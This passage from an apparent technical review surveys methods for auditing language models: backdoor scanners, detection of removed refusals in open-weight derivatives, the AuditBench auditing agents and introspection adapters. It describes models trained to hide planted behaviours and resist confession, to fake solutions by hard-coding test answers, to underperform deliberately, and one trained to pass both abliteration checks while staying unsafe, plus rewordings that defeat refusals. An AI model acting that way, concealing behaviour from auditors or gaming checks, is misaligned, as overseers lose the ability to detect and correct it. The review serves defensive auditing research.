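All the detection methods above need a trusted model for comparison, which an auditor may not have. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

Some scanners rely on the suspect model repeating training data it memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It samples text from the suspect model, looks for fragments of poisoned training data, and then tests candidate triggers by how strongly they draw the model's attention. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms, and no weights-only method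 for recovering triggers has a result as well tested.

This approach depends on the trigger appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of the sampling step on their own six models, comparing 2,000 samples from each suspect model with samples from its base model. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. Neither test covers the full scanner, but both suggest it is much better suited to finding memorised phrases than triggers defined by a subject or attitude.

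Hidden outputs may be easier to find than triggers. Perplexity differencing often revealed them without the trigger, and other scanners search for them directly. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier scanner, BAIT, which tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible hidden output. It then follows the continuations to which the model assigns high probability across many harmless prompts. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

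Hasan and Hossain's own method needs only text. It feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, so the conversation drifts away from its starting point and, they argue, towards the fine-tuning data. They tested six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, starting one conversation from each of 20 ordinary prompts per model. The method exposed a backdoor in five of the six models. Only 19.2 per cent of the 120 conversations did so, but 92 per cent of the method's detections were correct. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in just one of 120 cases.

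If every chain had an independent 19.2 per cent chance of success, 20 chains would miss a backdoor only about 1 per cent of the time. But no chain exposed the backdoor in one model, which shows that the chances vary between models, so running more chains may not help with the difficult ones. The method also produced two false detections. Cutting the chains from ten steps to four removed both and still exposed the backdoors in the same five models. The backdoors in this test produced explicitly malicious strings, which are easy to recognise. A backdoor that subtly slants a model's answers would be harder to notice, even if the loop triggered it.

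In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use trusted inputs instead of a trusted model. They make many small random changes to the suspect model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on a new input and on a set of inputs known to be normal. If the new input is ordinary, the losses tend to rise and fall together, because the model uses the same weights for both. A backdoor has to work without disturbing normal answers, so it should depend on different weights, and the loss on a triggered input should correlate less with the losses on normal inputs. Across several kinds of language-model backdoor, a score based on this correlation ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one with probability at least 0.98. Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, this method flags individual inputs, so it can block an attack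 in progress but cannot show that a model has no backdoor if the trigger has not yet appeared.

Researchers have tested most of these scanners on different sets of models, so the results are hard to compare. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored models for comparing scanners, with a range of triggers, behaviours, sizes and shares of poisoned data. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model and does not know whether the model is poisoned. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository is in a similar position, but often does not know which behaviour to look for.

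## Detecting removed refusal in open-weight derivatives

Thousands of public models comply with harmful requests because someone deliberately removed their refusals. Unlike backdoored models, they need no trigger, and the original model is usually available for comparison. Comparing the two can reveal direct edits to the refusal mechanism fairly reliably, but it works much less well when fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour and left the mechanism largely intact.

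### Counts and labels

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the newest systematic count. The team searched Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, with 55 keywords, collected everything that 15 known producers had published there, and used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 candidates. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, publishers uploaded 3,471 original models with deliberately altered safety behaviour, 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges, which combine the weights of several models. The rate of new originals rose from about 89 to 338 a month after an automated tool for removing refusal appeared in November 2025. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, so the counts are approximate.

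These models are a small part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,500 model repositories of all kinds in February 2026, so the uncensored share is about half a per cent. The share among language models is probably higher. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models, or at most 1.7 per cent. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models carried explicit tags for removed safeguards in July 2026.

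None of these counts measures how many publishers disclose the removal on the model card, the page that documents a model. 10a Labs searched mostly by keyword, so it would miss many publishers who said nothing. Of the originals it did find, 21 per cent had no sign of the technique in their metadata. In the 2025 count, only 16.5 per cent carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" mark. A model card may also lack useful information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 99.6 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models, but their quality was very uneven.

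### Refusal directions

Methods for detecting removed refusals build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024). The paper compared a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a direction that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduced the first effect. Suppressing the direction lowered refusal rates from 92–99 per cent to 2–6 per cent, while suppressing a random direction did not change them.

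*Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises two corrections to this account from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot perform, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Developers can also train a model to refuse along several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) examined three models trained this way and found seven or eight directions in each that were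 more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. An auditor who checks only one direction may miss a removal along another. A shift along a persona direction can also reduce refusals, as in Zhong and Li's experiments.

### Two traces of removal

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines two measurements. Models are commonly called "abliterated" if their makers suppressed refusal directions in the weights.

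The first measurement is how far harmful and harmless requests lie apart along the base model's refusal direction:

gap = average over the middle layers of (h_harmful − h_harmless) · r

ρ = gap in the suspect / gap in the base model

Here h_harmful and h_harmless are mean activations at the last token of the prompt, and r is the refusal direction at that layer, scaled to length 1. Hurtado used 500 pairs of prompts, matching each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic that starts with the same verb, so that r reflects refusal more than subject matter. If the gap is 2.0 in the base model and 0.3 in the suspect (invented values), ρ is 0.15. An intact model has a ρ near 1, and removing refusal pushes ρ towards 0.

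The second measurement uses the singular value decomposition of the weight change, ΔW, in the matrices that write to the residual stream:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

E₁ is the share of the change that lies in its strongest component. Removing a single direction changes each matrix by essentially one component, so E₁ is close to 1. A change spread equally over four components would have an E₁ of 0.25.

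E₁ also catches removals along several directions, which ρ can miss, but it responds to any concentrated edit. Hurtado took an abliterated model and trained it to refuse again. Its refusal rate returned to 100 per cent, but E₁ was still 1.0. Requiring the weight change to line up with the refusal direction did not help, because restoring refusals also changes the weights along that direction. Hurtado therefore standardises both measurements against a reference group of models and adds them:

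score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

### Error rates

Hurtado tested the score on 57 public models that complied with harmful requests and 37 benign derivatives, all from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Hurtado compared it with AMS, a scanner described in Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026). AMS measures how clearly a model's activations separate harmful from harmless content, with or without comparing the model to a verified baseline. For the error rates below, Hurtado set each threshold without using the model family under test.

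| Method | AUC | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measurements | 0.95 | 10 | 11 |
| Activation gap (ρ) | 0.84 | 17 | 27 |
| Weight concentration (E₁) | 0.90 | 28 | 11 |
| AMS with a baseline | 0.66 | 58 | 20 |
| AMS without a baseline | not given | 65 | 6 |

With one threshold for all model families, the combined score missed four of the 57 uncensored models and flagged five of the 37 benign ones. Merges were the hardest to classify, with two of nine wrongly flagged. The four missed models were made with ordinary abliteration.

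With so few models, the 11 per cent false alarm rate has a confidence interval of 3 to 22 per cent. If a whole repository were screened at the 11 per cent rate and 1.7 per cent of its models were uncensored, only about one flag in eight would be correct. Hurtado proposes using a flag to prompt a manual review, not to block a model.

Hurtado excluded a further 14 models that were labelled as having refusal removed but still refused. They made up about a fifth of the 71 labelled models that Hurtado fully processed, so labels are poor evidence that a removal worked. Because these models were excluded, the error rates do not show how the score handles partial or failed removals. The error rates also do not apply to an owner who tries to hide the change. Hurtado trained one model to pass both checks, and it still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test requests.

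### Establishing which base a model came from

Both measurements require the right base model, usually the chat-trained version, because a raw model has little refusal to lose. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed the public OLMo models through successive stages of training and found almost no refusal direction in the raw model, but a working one after the first stage of training on example answers. An auditor who used the raw model as the reference for ρ would therefore have almost nothing to compare the suspect with. E₁ is less sensitive to the choice of base model. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the raw model instead of its true base, E₁ fell only from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection.

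A deliberately false reference is more damaging. The audit missed the removal in both tests where the declared base was itself an abliterated relative of the suspect model. An auditor therefore has to get the base from its original developer and verify the file, ideally against a signed hash, instead of accepting whatever model the uploader names.

The uploader's declaration of the parent model is still the easiest starting point. Hugging Face has a tag for this, which *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses to track derivatives. 10a Labs could not determine the base model's origin for 6.3 per cent of the repositories it studied, mainly repackaged models with custom names. A model's configuration file often describes its architecture, which narrows down the possible parents.

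The auditor can then check the declaration against the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a similarity score that needs no prompts or training data. The score separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and compressed descendants from independently trained models, including distilled models, which imitate another model's outputs but do not inherit its weights. Rearranging the weights without changing what the model computes would make ΔW misleading, but the score remained stable. It works only on models with compatible architectures and cannot show which of two related models came first, so the auditor needs release dates and other records to determine the order.

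Compressed copies make up about two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs counted, and they present a further difficulty. Compression rounds the weights, which adds small errors throughout ΔW and could make a concentrated edit harder to detect. Hurtado's benign test set contained no compressed models. Activation measurements may be less affected. In Google's tests, compression to 4 or 8 bits changed the separation between harmful and harmless content by less than 5 per cent.

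### Deliberate removal, accidental damage and fewer excessive refusals

Refusals can also drop by accident during ordinary fine-tuning, or because a model was deliberately trained to answer harmless questions it used to refuse. The direction of the weight change helps distinguish a direct edit from accidental damage. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuning on a small number of samples changed the weights only 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the refusal direction still accounts for a tiny part of that change, whereas a direct edit lies almost entirely along refusal directions.

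This distinction fails when someone removes refusals by fine-tuning. The AMS technical paper, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), describes an "uncensored" fine-tune that complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests. Its activations still separated harmful from harmless content as clearly as those of intact models, and the direction of the separation had not changed. The refusal signal also survived the harmless fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues studied. Activations alone may therefore not reveal whether a publisher intended to remove refusals.

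How far the refusal direction moves is also a poor measure of damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of two small models with their chat-trained bases. Among the Llama derivatives, the cosine between the old and new refusal directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but across all the models studied, it was only weakly related to the overall loss of performance. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative, kept almost the same refusal direction but became much less safe.

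An auditor has to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones to recognise a legitimate reduction in excessive refusals. Han and Takahashi did this with 15 benchmarks. The table below shows the results for four of them as percentage-point changes from the base model, with positive numbers indicating improvements. The third column measures willingness to answer harmless requests.

| Derivative | Safety | Cyber safety | Harmless requests | General ability |
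|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labelled "Abliterated" | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama, code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama, CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Qwen, Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |

CyberXP_Agent comes closest to a legitimate reduction in refusals, since it answered more harmless requests with little loss of safety. Sushi-Coder looks damaged, because it complied with more harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. Deliberately removing refusal should, if successful, greatly reduce refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, but the model labelled "Abliterated" hardly changed on these benchmarks. An auditor relying only on its label would have ranked it as the most dangerous of the four.

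These patterns have exceptions, since deliberate removal and a badly calibrated attempt to reduce excessive refusals could produce the same scores. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open models, found that estimates of harmful compliance depended strongly on which judge scored borderline answers. Han and Takahashi used a majority vote of three judge models, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate errors that the judges share.

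### When a refusal test is enough

The simplest way to find an openly uncensored model is often to send it harmful requests and count the refusals. The fine-tune that complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests would fail even a short test, but AMS could not detect the change. AMS classified only 10 of 14 model configurations correctly in cross-validation. Hurtado's score did better, but Hurtado used a behavioural test to decide which models were uncensored. The error rates therefore show how well the internal measurements predict the result of that test, and can't show whether they are more accurate than the test itself.

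Speed is one reason to use an internal check. AMS runs pairs of prompts through a model without generating answers, which takes 10 to 40 seconds. That speed matters when screening thousands of models but saves little time when auditing one. Google also notes that someone can train a model to refuse well-known test prompts while still complying with others.

The results of refusal tests depend heavily on how requests are worded. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model fulfilled 13.1 per cent of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5 per cent in the most effective rewording. A high compliance rate on reworded requests is not by itself evidence of tampering, because the base model may have the same weakness, so the auditor should test the base model and the derivative with the same rewordings. Missing answers should also be counted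 separately from refusals. Another model in that study produced a recorded answer to only 63.8 per cent of prompts on one test, and counting the rest as refusals would have made it look safer than it was.

Whether a fine-tuned model appears to refuse can depend on how its answers are scored. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) scored one model's answers to harmful prompts in two ways. A search for standard opening phrases found refusals in 53.5 per cent of them, while a judge model found refusals in 97.5 per cent. A fine-tune that words its refusals differently could therefore seem to have lost them. Judge models can also make the opposite mistake. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), models that screen answers for harm can accept a harmful answer because it begins with a refusal. An auditor has to read some answers to the end to catch those that open with a refusal but go on to give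 harmful content.

Internal checks are most useful for finding edits that do not yet show in a model's behaviour. Hurtado edited one model along a direction perpendicular to its main refusal direction. The edited model gave no unsafe answers, so it would have passed a refusal test, and ρ stayed at 0.99. The weight check still detected the edit, with E₁ at 1.0. The edit was harmless, so this result was a reason to test further, not evidence of danger. For a backdoor that disables refusal only after a trigger, ρ would probably be no better than a refusal test, because the prompts used to compute it would not contain the trigger either.

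Models that reason before answering are harder to check with activations because some decide whether to refuse during their reasoning, after the point at which Hurtado measures ρ. For example, when Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards "evil", the remaining refusals appeared in its reasoning. E₁ does not depend on when the model decides, and it helped Hurtado's combined score detect uncensored reasoning models that ρ alone missed.

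## Auditing agents and models that describe their own changes

A diff gives the auditor lists of tokens, latents or passages, but someone still has to work out what the fine-tune does. Researchers have tried to automate this step in two ways. One is to give the evidence to an AI agent that can question the suspect model and test its guesses. The other is to train the suspect model to describe what fine-tuning changed in it.

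### The AuditBench models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models to measure how much each auditing tool helps an agent. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show in ordinary answers. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback.

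The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour, written as reports on fictional evaluations of PRISM-4.

According to Anthropic, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on more than half of the test prompts. The team therefore collected confessions with an automated attacker and had a language model rewrite them to remove the admission. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and another with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 models.

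The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the suspect model and has at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a classifier finds the planted behaviour among them. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The task is easier than a real audit because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. Every suspect model also has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

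### Success rates by tool

A model trained to keep a secret in conversation may reveal it in another format, and the best tools exploit this. In text completion, the model continues text that has no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The scaffolded versions use a second language model to generate up to 100 varied inputs at a time and pass all the results to the agent.

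| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri (summaries of automated test conversations) | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the document-trained models. On these, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after SFT and 82.6 per cent after KTO. The transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent across all tools. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points.

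The five internal tools were an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with SFT. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with SFT, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the KTO models.

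These results provide little evidence about model diffing, because the internal tools examined the suspect model without comparing it to another model. The SAE tool, for instance, listed the latents that were most active on 50 prompts, not those that had changed most. Many of the listed latents would probably be just as active in the base model.

The benchmark contained an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and found that in a fifth of them the suspect model had continued past its answer and made up a reply from the user. Nearly all of these models had been trained with KTO. On average, 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, and the scores above come from the repeated experiments. They then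 compared three of the retrained models with the base model and found further side effects, such as inventing a parameter count for PRISM-4. An agent that correctly reported one of these side effects would have received no credit.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the evidence separately by showing a classifier the planted behaviour and asking whether each piece of tool output pointed towards it. The classifier's task is easier than the agent's because the agent has to think of the behaviour itself.

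The SAE did help with a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion. This example somewhat overstates how well the internal tools work, since the model was one of 12 on which the team had tuned them.

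The SAE did not help with a model that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. It surfaced a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coded answers. The agent made a similar mistake with a model that grows increasingly peppy over a conversation. The Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

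The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words that the model would probably have generated anyway. Scaffolding helps largely because it takes these choices away from the agent.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the suspect model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that defer to mistaken users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these too.

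The gap does not always appear. Kocher and colleagues let a GPT-5 agent question both the base model and the fine-tune, and it scored higher when it also had the token list from Diff Mining. However, their fine-tuned models had each trained on a single subject, so a list full of baking words required much less inference than a latent about programming formats.

### Adding the base model

Later tests on AuditBench used tools that do compare the suspect model with another model. One of these, perplexity differencing, was the most helpful tool in the test that evaluated it.

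*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method that edits the suspect model before questioning it. It takes the singular value decomposition of each weight change and keeps only the strongest part:

W_truncated = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The strongest part of the weight change might hold the planted behaviour, and the weaker parts might hold the training against confession. If so, the truncated model would keep the behaviour without the concealment. This approach is motivated partly by how concentrated the weight changes are. In the AuditBench model examined most closely, the strongest part made up at least half of the change in most matrices (E₁ ≥ 0.5, in Hurtado's terms).

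Each truncated model answered 15 general questions, such as which quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. It succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of document-trained models, but only 18 to 38 per cent of transcript-trained ones. Before truncation, for example, the model that praises Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer about hedging too much. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

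Truncation may fail on transcript-trained models because they never learned to describe their behaviour. Before any training against confession, they confessed 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for document-trained models, so removing the concealment reveals little. Their weight changes are also less concentrated, so the strongest part may not separate the behaviour from the concealment. Even in the cases where truncation succeeds, nobody has confirmed that the weight changes divide this way.

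The scores can't be compared directly with the original agent's, because GPT-5 is a different investigator and could not ask follow-up questions, and because the published examples come from a smaller Qwen version of the benchmark. Even ignoring these differences, the scores are only slightly better than the 83 to 87 per cent that scaffolded text completion achieved, without a base model, on document-trained models.

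Auditing a model with several behaviours requires more than one part. For the Llama model with 52 hidden biases about reward models, the strongest part alone revealed nothing. With two parts, the investigator found three biases. With three parts, it again found three and also suspected that reward models were involved. An auditor would not know in advance how many parts to keep.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests truncation alongside adversarial decoding, which works on outputs. Like Goodfire's amplification, adversarial decoding exaggerates the difference between two models' logits, so that tokens the suspect would almost never produce begin to appear. It matched truncation's performance without needing the weights or even the base model, since the reference can be a model prompted to behave safely.

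### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Asking a model about itself is the easiest way to audit it, but the answers are unreliable without special training. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it with 52 biases, and concluded that simple self-reports from this model often contain too many errors to use in a real audit.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to give better answers. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), starts with thousands of fine-tunes of one base model whose behaviour is already known. It then trains a single LoRA adapter, a small weight change that anyone can attach to any of them:

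W = W_base + ΔW_i + B · A

Training keeps ΔW_i, the weight change made by fine-tune i, fixed and updates only the adapter's matrices, B and A. The goal is for every fine-tune to describe itself correctly when the adapter is attached. To audit a new fine-tune of the same base model, the auditor attaches the trained adapter and asks the question used in training.

In the first test, each of 4,760 fine-tunes had a favourite topic, such as American basketball, that it brought up only after a secret three-digit code. The adapter trained on 4,660 of them. When the team asked the other 100 what topic they had trained on, a judge rated the answers from a small Qwen model 4.76 out of 5 on average for similarity to the truth. Asking the same fine-tunes 20 ordinary questions without the adapter averaged 1.38. The adapter worked without the code, and it did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible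 character instead. A second adapter learned to summarise the news event a fine-tune had trained on and scored 4.22.

Each adapter did hardly better than no adapter on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. DIT therefore reports only the kind of change that its training covered, and the tests give no reason to expect it to mention a side effect. It can't identify triggers either. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code, the adapters found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models tested. A model can recognise a code without being able to state it, just as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form.

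### Introspection Adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same basic design with a larger model and more varied training. Their fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B fall into eight groups, including backdoors, harmful and harmless role-play, rare quirks, and bad behaviour mixed with distracting habits. After the first round of training, a judge scored the adapter's reports on fine-tunes that the adapter had not been trained on. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) in a second round to train the adapter to prefer the accurate reports to the invented ones.

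With this adapter as a tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. The comparison probably predates the retraining of the KTO models, since the best prompting tool scores 58.0 per cent on the revised benchmark. The adapter's lead may therefore have shrunk or disappeared. It still drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models.

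Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models very different from those it was trained on. Nine had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English, so their training data looked harmless or unreadable. A summary of the adapter's reports, with five guesses, included the compliance with harmful requests in 57.8 per cent of attempts, though the reports never mentioned a cipher. In the model with 52 biases, answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the model had picked up by generalising, without direct training. But the model never stated the goal behind all the biases, which was to score well with reward models.

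The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model. *WaXup* (2026) extends the training set by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tunes and labelling each merged model with both behaviours.

The adapter's main weakness is false reports. It tends to falsely report behaviours from its training when a model has none of them, especially on the base model. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers from two models that do underperform, and in 15.8 per cent of answers from AuditBench models that do not. A single report of underperformance is therefore weak evidence, but the difference between the rates is informative if the auditor can measure it on comparable models.

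The mix of training examples affects what the adapter reports. In an experiment without the DPO round, including models with harmless role-play in the training data lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The team suspects that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. An adapter trained mostly on harmful models may have the opposite bias, which AuditBench cannot penalise because all of its models have hidden behaviours.

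A suspect base model is less of a problem for the adapters than for the trait monitor, which cannot detect misalignment that was present at the start. The team trained adapters on two AuditBench models as if they were clean base models. The adapters still mentioned the hidden behaviour in 8 and 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained.

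In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that Introspection Adapters missed some of seven planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter uses the fine-tune's training data as well as the model. It detected all seven, including where the model had become broadly misaligned in a way that the data alone did not predict, and it reported invented behaviours roughly half as often. Because it needs the training data, it would suit a developer or a fine-tuning service, but not someone who has only downloaded the weights.

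### Side effects in public fine-tunes

The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) is the only one of these adapters trained specifically to report side effects. Yoshida and colleagues measured existing side effects in their 213 public fine-tunes rather than planting new ones. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5 and subtracted the base model's average score in each of 13 categories. They converted each difference to a five-step scale from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier" and used it as the correct answer to questions such as how safe the model now is on weapons.

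DAIA also receives different inputs. A standard introspection adapter works from the input x to each matrix, and its output is simply added to that of the fine-tune. DAIA computes

output = W_base · x + B · [A₁ · norm(W_base · x) ; A₂ · norm(ΔW · x)]

where norm rescales a vector and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The adapter can therefore use what the base model computes and what the fine-tune adds as separate pieces of information. This requires the fine-tune's change as a separate add-on, such as a LoRA file. When the team fed both branches the sum of the two inputs, a combined score for direction and degree on the hardest test fell from 32.5 to 17.5.

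The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier". The test fine-tunes came from publishers whose models were not in the training set. In the last two columns, the adapters had not been trained on the safety categories either.

| Method | Qwen (%) | Gemma (%) | Qwen, new categories (%) | Gemma, new categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
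| Asking the fine-tune directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Classifier on activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

DAIA had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons, but it beat always giving the most common answer by only 7 to 8 points in three of them and by less than 1 point in the fourth. Some of this lead may come from favouring common answers. On Gemma, DAIA scored below the standard adapter in both tests when each answer was given equal weight. The test set was also small, at roughly a tenth of the 213 fine-tunes.

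Unlike a classifier, an adapter can produce a written report. The team asked for a description of how the answers had changed, and a judge compared it with ten reference reports based on the actual answers. DAIA scored higher than the standard adapter in all six comparisons, and both did far better than the fine-tunes without an adapter.

DAIA can report changes that nobody planted, with modest accuracy, when the auditor asks about the right category. All 13 categories concern compliance with harmful requests, so the questions would not reveal a secret loyalty or a false belief.

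### Checking what a model reports

A model's fluent report may be invented, and readers can't tell from the wording. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for evidence in the network. The researchers trained models to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, and some of the models could then describe those preferences accurately without being trained to describe themselves. In the accurate models, the internal components that influenced the choices overlapped more with those that influenced the descriptions than in the less accurate ones. So far this method works only in that restricted setting.

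Another check is to train the suspect model on the reported behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3 to 25 per cent of the suspect's parameters on a particular behaviour, which then appears more strongly in models that already had it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour. An auditor could run this test on each of an agent's ten guesses, with the base model as the control.

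## Telling harmless changes from dangerous ones

Most of the differences that a diff finds are stylistic. Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, using 1,000 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. They found that the fine-tuned model gave unethical or dangerous advice, but this difference applied to only 3.4 per cent of the 500 further pairs of answers they checked. Another difference, that it wrote shorter answers, applied to 82.6 per cent. The average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

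This imbalance is unsurprising, because every fine-tuning example teaches the model something about length, layout and subject, whatever else it teaches. An auditor who ranks differences by size will therefore see formatting changes first.

Filtering by subject removes some of this material. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Emerge, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. It assigns each test question to one of 15 subjects and drops questions whose subject matches the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on insecure code, for example, it drops requests for malware. The remaining questions measure how far misbehaviour has spread. An auditor still has to check the dropped questions, because they cover the subject where a narrowly harmful fine-tune would do its damage.

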